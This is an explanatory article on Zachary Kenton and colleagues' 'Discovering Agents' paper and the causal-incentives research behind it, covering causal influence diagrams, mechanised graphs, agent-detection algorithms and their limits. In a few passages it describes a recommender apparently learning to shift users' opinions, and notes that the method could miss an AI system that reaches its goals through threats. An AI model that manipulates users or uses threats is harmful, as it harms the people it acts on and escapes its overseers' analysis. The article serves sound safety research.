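# Zachary Kenton and the causal definition of an agent in the causal incentives program

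## Kenton, the causal incentives group and the diagrams it uses

Zachary Kenton researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended. He is the first author of *Discovering Agents*, which he and five co-authors released as a preprint in 2022 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, their summary of the paper on DeepMind's website, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. *Discovering Agents* belongs to a line of work that uses causal diagrams to predict what an AI system has an incentive to do, and it takes most of its vocabulary from that work.

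In an undated forum profile, Kenton says he is a research scientist on DeepMind's alignment team and has a PhD in theoretical physics, on string theory and cosmology. Between his PhD and DeepMind, he worked at Mila, the deep learning institute in Montreal, and in Oxford at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and OATML, a machine learning group. He later worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The bibliography ML Anthology lists him as first author of a 2024 paper on this problem, in which weak language models judge strong ones. He also co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety for artificial general intelligence.

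This line of work is based in the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to an FHI news item, Ryan Carey, then at the institute, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020 with researchers from Oxford and Toronto. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls that he and Everitt had already talked in 2019 about whether the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl might help with problems in AI safety.

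Kenton can probably be described as a collaborator who led one of the Causal Incentives Working Group's papers. The group counts *Discovering Agents* as its own, but the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) included a slide of thirteen members from seven institutions, and Kenton and his co-authors Ramana Kumar and Sebastian Farquhar were not on it.

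Everitt is an author of all but two of the papers on the group's list. Carey was joint first author of the 2021 paper that settled the main incentive concepts, and later worked with Everitt on human control and safe shutdown. Jonathan Richens worked on a causal definition of harm, and then showed with Everitt that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to generalise robustly. Matt MacDermott used mechanised causal graphs, the extended diagrams on which *Discovering Agents* relies, to distinguish between decision theories. Kumar worked with Everitt on reward tampering, where a system interferes with the source of its own reward, and on diagrams of proposed designs for safe AI. All of these researchers except Carey co-wrote *Discovering Agents*.

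### Causal models and interventions

One small example is enough to introduce the group's tools. An agent takes an action A, the action affects a state S, and the state determines a reward R:

A → S → R

Let the action, state and reward each be either 0 or 1. The state matches the action nine times in ten, and the reward equals the state.

A structural causal model makes this description precise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes the definition from Pearl. The model consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its own noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent. The dependencies between variables may not form a cycle. All the randomness comes from the noise terms. In the example, the noise term for S equals 1 with probability 0.1, and when it does, S takes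 the opposite value to A.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. Formally, it replaces the function that normally produces the variable with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing the variable. Suppose a coin flip decides A. Someone who sees that S is 1 should conclude that A was 1 with probability 0.9. But *setting* S to 1 reveals nothing about A, whose probability of being 1 stays at 0.5, because influence runs only in the direction of the arrows. (Carey makes the same point, with the same numbers, about a sprinkler and a lawn.) An intervention can also change the function instead of fixing the value, for instance by making S normally come out opposite to A. Everitt and his co-authors call this a soft intervention, and *Discovering Agents* relies on it heavily.

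The group's models include functions and noise terms because its incentive definitions use counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A table of probabilities for each arrow would predict the result of every intervention, but it is not enough to answer these questions. For example, in a rival model the state might copy the action 80% of the time, stick at 1 for 10% and stick at 0 for 10%. Experiments on A and S cannot distinguish this model from the original, since the state matches the action nine times in ten in both. But the models differ on whether, in a case where A and S were both 1, S would still have been 1 had A been 0. In the original it never would, and in the rival it would one time in nine. Carey acknowledges that, without further assumptions, experiments cannot settle questions that compare two incompatible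 worlds.

### Adding decisions and utilities

Influence diagrams began as a tool of decision analysis, used to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a system will do once trained to maximise an objective. Their causal influence diagram, or CID, is a causal graph with three kinds of variable: decisions (drawn as squares), utilities (diamonds) and chance variables (circles). Utilities have no outgoing arrows. In the example, A is the decision, R is the utility and S is a chance variable.

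Unlike the other variables, the decision has no function until the agent supplies one. This function, called a decision rule, picks an action based on what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness. An arrow into a decision therefore marks information available when the agent chooses. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw the one-step problem with an initial state that the agent observes before acting. The bare example has no such arrow, so its decision rule simply picks 0 or 1, or randomizes between them. An agent with several decisions has a rule for each, and the rules together are its policy. Once the policy is set, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model again, and one can compute the expected utility. Always choosing 1 gives an expected utility of 0.9 and always choosing 0 gives 0.1, so the optimal policy is to choose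 1.

A game graph extends this to several agents and uses colour to show which decisions and utilities belong to whom. Suppose a supervisor looks at S and issues a rating, and the reward R now depends on that rating. The rating is a second decision and, if the supervisor cares about accuracy, its accuracy is a second utility. The graph might show A and R in blue, and the rating and its accuracy in red. Each agent maximises only the utilities of its own colour, but its best policy may depend on the other agent's policy.

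Analysing incentives this way works only if the arrows are right. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows two diagrams of the same situation, both acceptable under an older, weaker notion of a causal influence diagram. One lacks an arrow from a variable to the utility, and only the other, which is fully causal, gives the correct incentives.

### Which variables an agent has reason to influence

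The group's early definitions were too broad. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observed that under a 2019 definition a chess program always had an incentive to intervene on its opponent's resignation, even when it had no way to bring it about. They wanted a concept for variables that an agent both can influence and gains from influencing. The 2021 paper calls this an instrumental control incentive.

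The definition is easiest to grasp through a device that Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only by way of a variable X, and the other has all the remaining effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, changing the first copy alone can change the expected utility. In symbols, write X(d) for the value X would take if the decision were d. The condition is that for some d

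E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take the agent's observations as given.

In the example, the optimal action is 1 and the expected reward is 0.9. Feeding a 0 into the copy that reaches S lowers the expected reward to 0.1. Because these expected rewards differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on S.

The diagram is useful because one usually does not have the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a CID with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. S lies on the path A → S → R, so the diagram allows such an incentive on S.

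If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so changing the first copy has no effect. For the other half of the proof, they take a graph with such a path and build a model in which every variable along the path equals the one before it. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if X had the value it takes when the agent chooses 0.

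The test shows only whether an incentive is possible, which is why the theorem uses the word "allows". If the state in the example came out opposite to the action half the time, the agent's choice would make no difference and there would be no incentive on S, even though the diagram would be the same. A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, provided the diagram is correct. If there is a path, a designer has a reason to look more closely.

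Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts. Here A is the choice of posts, S is the user's opinions and R is clicks, with an added arrow from A to R because posts also attract clicks directly. Opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the system may have an incentive to change them, perhaps because a more emotional user clicks more predictably. It is hard to stop posts from affecting opinions, but designers can change the objective. If they reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's *original* opinions, the arrow from S to R disappears, and so does the incentive. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions.

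*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to a training method for tasks with many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all future rewards, so paths run from each action through every later state, and there is a control incentive on all of those states. *MONA* trains each action only on its immediate reward and on approval. Under the path test, there is then a control incentive only on the state that directly follows the action and on those two rewards.

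### Responses and side effects

A response incentive runs in the other direction, from the world to the decision. A variable has one if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. In the version of the example with an initial state, if that state determines whether S normally matches the action or is normally its opposite, an agent that observes the state should act on it, so there is a response incentive. In a diagram with a single decision, a response incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path still leads from X to the decision after every information arrow that cannot help the agent choose better is removed.

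A response incentive can be desirable or undesirable, depending on the variable. A designer wants an AI system to respond to its shutdown button. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and race affects which school they attended. Under the test, there is a possible response incentive on race, through the school, even though race is not an input. There is none on gender, which is an input but carries no useful information in that model.

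Neither concept covers side effects. Carey adds one that does, the impact incentive, in a thesis chapter that extends the 2021 paper. The definition uses a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected distance from the value it would have had under the baseline exceeds the threshold. Suppose the action in the example also affects the wear on a machine, W, and the reward does not depend on wear. No path runs from A through W to R, so there is no instrumental control incentive on W. But if choosing 1 causes wear and the baseline is to choose 0, every optimal policy causes wear, and there is an impact incentive on W. The graphical condition is also looser than the one for instrumental control incentives, since it requires only that W and some utility both lie downstream of the decision.

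Carey points out an odd consequence of this. A designer who penalises the agent for wear adds a path from A through W to a utility, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on W that it didn't have before. The incentive is to keep wear close to the baseline.

### Who draws the squares

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph cannot show whether one incentive is stronger than another, and that the analyst has to know the causal relationships before applying these tests. They argue, reasonably, that these relationships often follow from design choices, since the people who build a system know what it observes and what it is rewarded for.

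That reply does not help much with the more basic choice of what to count as the agent. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent can be defined in two ways without changing the program or its behaviour. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on a path from decision to utility, and there can be an instrumental control incentive on it. If the agent is only the component that picks the action and the estimate is its utility, the next state is no longer on such a path, because the estimate depends on the current state and the action, and so there is no incentive.

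Before applying the incentive tests, someone has to decide which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to. Kenton and colleagues ask how one can know that a causal influence diagram (CID) accurately models a training setup, and they propose finding the decisions and utilities by experiment.

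## How "Discovering Agents" defines and finds an agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) derive their definition of an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. An agent chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants. If it expected a different outcome, it would act differently, and an experimenter can test whether it does.

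Kenton and colleagues count a firm that sets its price to maximise profit as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They count a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe as a non-agent. The rock's size is also "optimal", since no other size would reduce the flow of water more, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

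*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already formalised Dennett's idea in another way. It describes a system either as a device, by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that the system pursues. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as the system's behaviour is observed. A falling stone is easier to understand as a device, because a wish to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to understand as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words, while the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers.

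Kenton and colleagues interpret this approach as a test of how much a goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour, and they raise two objections to it. First, the test fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. If a mouse can only go left or right, "it goes right" is already as short as any description that mentions a goal. Second, the test uses only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent because the rock is exactly the size we would expect if its goal were to block the pipe.

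The second objection seems more serious, though a record of behaviour in enough different circumstances (the same rock in several pipes, say) would partly answer it. Orseau and colleagues need only observations, but Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires someone to change how the world works, let the system find out, and see what it does.

### Variables for the rules themselves

An ordinary causal graph can show that a decision D affects a position X, but it has no variable for the rule by which D affects X, so it cannot show anything responding to a change in that rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable. The mechanism variable represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes. For a position on an icy floor, it could be the probability of slipping, and for a decision, it is the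 decision rule.

Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, and arrows can also run between mechanism variables. The whole diagram is called a mechanised causal graph. Its object-level part cannot contain cycles, but its mechanism part can contain them because two agents can each choose a policy in response to the other's.

Kenton and colleagues adapted these graphs from the mechanised causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which they cited as forthcoming. Everitt co-wrote both papers. Hammond and colleagues start with a game whose decisions and utilities are already labelled, and they add mechanism variables to show what each agent's policy depends on. Kenton and colleagues leave out the labels because they want to discover them.

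"Discovering Agents" also takes from Hammond and colleagues a distinction between interventions made before and after agents choose their policies. In their running example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm decides whether to offer the worker a job without being able to observe how hard-working the worker is. If someone forces the worker to go to university after both have settled on their policies, the intervention is post-policy, and the firm treats the degree as it would any other. If instead a lottery decides who goes, and everyone knows this in advance, the intervention is pre-policy, and the firm can choose its policy knowing that a degree is no longer evidence of hard work.

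In a mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention sets an object-level variable and a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable. The test for agency uses pre-policy interventions because a system can adapt only to a change it can learn about.

Repetition can give an animal or a learning program the chance to learn about a change. If an experimenter puts a mouse in the same small world again and again, a change to a mechanism holds in every episode, so the mouse can learn about it. A change to an object-level variable happens in a single episode, after the mouse has finished learning. The experimenter measures the mouse's decision rule by watching many episodes once its behaviour has settled, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

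In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues derive a link between mechanisms from ordinary causal arrows by considering a repeated decision. In their example, a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one, and that reward depends on how the machines pay out. They leave the events of round one out of the graph, which turns this chain into a direct arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy. They then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that changing the payouts means changing them in both rounds and observing the policy means observing it in round two. In the resulting mechanised graph, the policy responds to the payout mechanism, and this link represents the program's learning.

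### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise (X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not (U). The object-level graph is

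D → X → U

and the mechanisms of X and U are the numbers p and q.

If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so it should go right. If the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left, so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, since the mouse now usually ends up on the side it did not choose. In general, the advantage of going right is

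(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is 0.4 with the original numbers. A mouse that knows about these changes and wants the cheese will adapt its decision rule to both p and q. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow into the decision rule from the position mechanism and another from the cheese mechanism.

Some experiments would miss these links. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the advantage of going right to 0.1, but right is still the better choice, so the mouse does not change its behaviour. Changing p to 0.25 and q to 0.1 at the same time leaves the advantage at 0.4. An experimenter has to try a range of values for one mechanism while holding the other fixed.

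The links between mechanisms point in the opposite direction to the object-level arrows. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but the rule for where the cheese lies affects the mouse's policy. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits the researcher Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future.

Such links conflict with a common assumption in research on causality, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), this principle means that changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about any other. In the paper's example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in about the same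 way in both countries.

The mouse example violates both parts of the principle. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and someone who knows only that the mouse has learned to go right can infer that p and q are probably both above one half or both below it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that matters to the agent's choice of that rule. They expect it to fail for much sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. They also hope their method can find where the principle fails, so that researchers can keep using it elsewhere.

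### Telling what the mouse values

The mouse responds to both mechanisms, but it wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a means to it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the goal from the means by cutting variables off from their effects. To cut the mouse's position, X, off from U, for instance, the experimenter changes the cheese mechanism so that finding cheese no longer depends on position. This is a pre-policy intervention, so the mouse knows about it.

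Take a link from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. It is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism, under at least one such intervention, when everything that W directly affects ignores W.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism, under every such intervention, when everything that V directly affects ignores V.

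The first condition requires that W matter for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. The second requires that V respond because of what V can bring about.

The link from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule meets both conditions. The first holds because the mouse responds to q, and U has no effects in the graph that would need to be cut. For the second, suppose the floor always carries the mouse to the right, whatever it chooses. The mouse then finds the cheese with probability q under either choice. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse less likely to find the cheese but gives it no reason to choose differently, so its decision rule stays the same.

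The link from the position mechanism fails the first condition because the mouse values its position only as a means of getting cheese. Suppose the mouse gets cheese with probability 0.9 wherever it ends up. Both choices are then worth 0.9 for any value of p, so the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is.

The second condition is needed because mechanisms can be linked without any agent. If a more slippery floor also made the cheese slide to the left, the cheese mechanism would respond to the position mechanism. But the cheese variable, U, has no effects in the graph, so this response cannot be for the sake of anything downstream. The link therefore fails the second condition, and the cheese does not count as a decision-maker.

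### Three algorithms

Algorithm 1 finds the mechanised graph by experiment. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does under any setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. Because the other variables are fixed, the test detects only direct influence, and it works even when the graph has cycles. The mouse example has six variables, including the mechanisms, which make thirty ordered pairs. Seven of these get an arrow: two at the object level, one from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable, and two into the decision rule from the other mechanisms. The algorithm then tests each link between mechanisms against the two conditions and marks the terminal ones.

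This may take many experiments. In the comments under a forum post that shares the paper's title, Kenton (2022) estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he added that he had not considered the question in detail. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but for each pair, the procedure as written may have to go through every combination of values of the other variables, and ten other yes-or-no variables already have 1,024 combinations. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist, though they usually require further assumptions.

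Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities whose mechanisms are connected by terminal edges get the same colour, which means they belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule, so D is a decision, U a utility of the same colour and X a chance variable, as one would draw them by hand.

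Algorithm 3 works in the reverse direction, starting from a game graph and giving every variable a mechanism. It then draws a link from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule if knowing that mechanism could matter for choosing the best rule. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published a purely graphical test for this in 2003. They applied it to decision rules, and Kenton and colleagues use a version extended to all variables. The test adds an extra cause to the variable and checks whether that cause could still carry information about the agent's later utility once the decision and the agent's observations are known. In the mouse example, both X and U pass the test.

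A link from a utility's mechanism is terminal if a causal path runs from the decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities. The preprint's text includes the restriction to utilities, but its pseudocode omits it, so anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would also mark the link from the mouse's position mechanism as terminal.

### What the theorems guarantee

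Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, with at least one of each, and no causal path of the relevant kind connects them to another agent's.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds in the best possible way in every situation it might face.
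3. An agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always picks among them in the same fixed order.
4. Only decision rules have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can take this into account.

This result is Theorem 1. The proof starts with a decision and one of the agent's utilities. The first assumption ensures that a causal path connects them. The fifth lets the experimenter make the utility copy the decision, as in Everitt and colleagues' proof about instrumental control incentives, so the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter then reverses the rule for the utility, the agent switches to 0, which reveals a link from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. When the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good. The third assumption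 ensures that the agent then does not switch without a reason, so the link is terminal.

The proof must also show that no other variable gets the wrong label. If a variable is not a utility and the experimenter has cut it off from everything it affects, changing its mechanism cannot affect any agent's expected utility. No decision rule responds, so no terminal edge leaves the mechanism. For variables that are not decisions, Kenton and colleagues appeal to the fourth assumption, which they describe as a weak form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The algorithm recognises decisions by their incoming terminal edges, so this comes close to assuming that there are no false positives. They say that under weaker conditions Algorithm 2 still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

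Theorem 1 is best read as a consistency result. If a system already consists of ideal agents as game theory describes them, the causal test finds exactly those agents. The theorem does not show that everything the test picks out in a less idealized system should be called an agent.

Under the same assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original (Theorem 2). The same holds when starting from a mechanised graph, provided that every mechanism with an incoming link also has an incoming terminal edge (Theorem 3). Without this condition, the conversion can lose information, because a game graph cannot represent a link between, for example, the mechanisms of two chance variables.

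The preprint's abstract refers to an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The published abstract, as reprinted by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more qualified. It refers to discovering the *presence* of agents, "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The modeller has to choose the variables, which the algorithms take as given.

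Kenton and colleagues consider all the assumptions except the first fairly benign, and they give examples that break the first. The second also seems hard for real systems to meet. After the cheese has moved, a mouse that learns slowly might keep going to the right, and the experimenter would miss the link. A mouse that sometimes changes its habits for no reason could lead the experimenter to infer a link that does not exist.

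## The definition tested on hard cases, AI systems and objections

### Thermostats, trained policies and language models

People are an easy case for the causal definition. They usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and an experimenter can tell them about those consequences. Thermostats are a harder case. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent on its own. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its creation process together count as an agent.

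The same goes for most systems that learn by reinforcement. During training, the program adjusts its policy according to what its actions achieve. Afterwards the policy is usually frozen, and it responds to each situation as before even if that no longer brings any reward. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, though they admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient.

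This definition covers many objects. If a plumber cuts a rock to fit a pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass the test, because the plumber would have cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe. A system that fails the test can still cause harm, since a frozen policy can do whatever its training prepared it to do.

In the comments under Kenton's forum post, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that evolution in another environment would have produced other reflexes. He therefore attributed the decision behind the reflex to evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. He said humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant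 probably does not quite. He called his thoughts on this half-developed.

Language models are an awkward case for this distinction. Suppose a model with frozen weights controls the heater and receives a message that the heater now cools the room. A capable model will then turn the heater off when the room gets cold. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If it means the whole mapping from text to actions that the weights determine, the policy is the same and the message is just one more observation. But the policy has changed if it means the way the model responds to temperatures for the rest of the session, and it changed because the model's actions now have different effects.

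It seems more reasonable to say that the policy has changed, since the other answer would disqualify people too. One could describe a person as a fixed mapping from everything they have seen and heard to what they do next, and then nothing they learned would change their policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a set-up that suits this case, in which an agent learns which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. Its regret is the difference in utility between that policy and the best policy for the changed environment. A language model would then be a proper agent to the extent that its regret stays low across many kinds of change without retraining.

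Such an experiment would be more convincing if the experimenter rewired the heater without telling the model, then checked whether the model infers the change from the temperature readings. A false message about the heater would change the model's behaviour just as a true one would. The model's goal may also come from its instructions, in which case the agent is arguably the model together with its prompt.

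### A recommender that learns from past users

To address the problem of a recommender that shifts users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues proposed in *Agent Incentives* to reward it for predicted clicks, so that no path runs from the posts D through the user's later opinions H₂ to the predicted clicks U.

Companies commonly fit click-prediction models to data on past users. If those users had reacted differently to the posts they saw, the data would have been different, and so would the rule for predicting clicks. Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graph therefore has a link from the mechanism of H₂ to the mechanism of U, and another from the mechanism of U to the recommender's decision rule.

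For example, suppose that angry posts make users angrier, and that angrier users click more. A model fitted to past behaviour will predict many clicks from a run of angry posts, so the recommender will learn to show them. If the same posts bored users, it would learn to avoid them. So the recommender's policy depends on how posts change opinions, even though the ordinary diagram has no arrow from changed opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret the recommender as influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

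The problem is visible only in the mechanised graph and is lost when their second algorithm turns that into a game graph. The predicted clicks have no effects in the diagram, so the link into their mechanism is not terminal. The algorithm therefore returns the 2021 diagram unchanged. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming link.

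They think this condition is often reasonable, because researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. It looks harder to meet in machine learning, where engineers often fit the objective to data about people. If the system's behaviour affects those people, the condition may well fail.

The conclusion of the 2021 paper, *Agent Incentives*, holds for the system it describes. Everitt and colleagues required the predictions to leave out the effect of changed opinions, and they suggested training the model on the clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. But the same diagram also fits a system for which the conclusion fails. In his thesis, Carey builds this requirement into the diagram by making the reward the number of clicks users would give if they had seen only inert posts, which don't change their opinions. Nobody can observe those hypothetical clicks,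 though Carey cites work that infers them, under certain assumptions, from gradual shifts in users' behaviour.

### The actor and the critic

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised another doubt about incentive analysis in 2019, in a private communication that Kenton and colleagues cite. His doubt concerns a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate.

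The earlier example A → S → R, in which the state usually matches the action, can show how this works. A well-trained critic estimates a reward of 0.9 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 0, so the actor chooses 1. Call the critic's list of estimates Q and its estimate for the chosen action Y. The critic's utility is

W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

An apparently reasonable diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as an ordinary variable. The only path from Q to W then runs through Y, so the test finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which are not on that path. But the system clearly does try to influence both, because it is trained to choose actions that lead to high reward.

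The causal test reveals the error. Suppose the state now normally comes out opposite to the action. The critic's best estimates become 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 0, and the actor switches to 0. But if an experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing 1. The state's mechanism therefore affects the actor's decision rule only through the critic's. The algorithms find two agents with different utilities, since the actor values a high estimate and the critic values an accurate one.

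The single-agent test is undefined for the corrected diagram. Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its own utility, and Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new multi-agent concept to capture the pair's joint influence on the state and reward.

They also offer a coarser diagram that omits the critic's estimates, Y and W, leaving only A → S → R. In this diagram, a change to the state mechanism directly changes the actor's policy, because the critic's adjustment is now part of how that policy responds. A is the decision, R is the utility, and S lies on the path between them, so the single-agent test now allows an incentive to influence both the state and the reward, as expected. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) later proved that this coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, and that its single agent has the reward as its utility.

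This is a good answer to Christiano's example, but everyone already knew which result the analysis should give. In an unfamiliar system with many parts, an analyst might choose too fine a level of detail and conclude that no part pursues a dangerous goal, when the parts pursue one together. Analysing such a system at several levels would be sensible.

### Agents that the method merges or misses

Kenton and colleagues report two cases in which their method returns the wrong game graph. Both break the assumption that each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group of their own.

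The assistance game models a robot that helps a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The two each act twice and have the same utility, but only the human knows the human's preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. The first algorithm gives what Kenton and colleagues believe is the correct mechanised graph, but the second merges the human and the robot into a single agent. It gives all four decisions the same colour because terminal edges connect them all to one utility.

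For some purposes a perfectly cooperative pair may be as good as one agent, but this model is meant to capture the difference in what they know. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might distinguish such a pair from a single agent by checking for cycles among the decision rules, since an agent that remembers enough of its past should not produce any.

In the other case, a red agent's decision affects only a blue agent's utility, while the blue agent's decision affects the red agent's utility. The red agent can still benefit from its policy because the blue agent responds to it. But the object-level graph has no path from the red agent's decision to its utility, and the assumptions rule out agents that strategise through other agents' responses. The algorithm therefore labels the red agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

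Threats can work this way. A landlord may gain nothing from suing a tenant who has not paid, but a reputation for suing makes tenants pay. The method could fail to detect an AI system that achieved its goals through threats or a reputation. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their policies this way.

### Different variables, different labels

Even when the assumptions hold, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings:

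blueprint → thermometer → correctness

If a modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness as variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the builders read blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

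These answers are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means different things in different models. If the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism describes how builders turn it into a thermometer. If the model leaves the blueprint out, the mechanism describes what kind of thermometer gets made, which includes the designer's choice.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, which includes the boundary one draws around the system. In support, it quotes Kenton and colleagues' narrower admission that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables.

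The thermometer example supports a more modest conclusion, because all three models include someone trying to make a good thermometer, though the choice and the goal are in different places. Where the goal is placed can still matter a great deal. If the mouse model left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to value being on the right for its own sake. Similarly, when the test labels a variable as a utility, the system might value it only as a means to something the modeller left out. An investigator can therefore tell an AI system's final goals from its instrumental ones only after thinking of the final goals.

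### What makes something a mechanism?

The method also assumes that someone has already divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Carey objected in his comment that physical systems do not come with such a division. Someone has to decide what counts as a policy. An action cannot go back and influence the policy that produced it, so the policy can respond only to some representation of the action's effects, and someone also has to decide which of the policy's causes are such representations. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it in practice.

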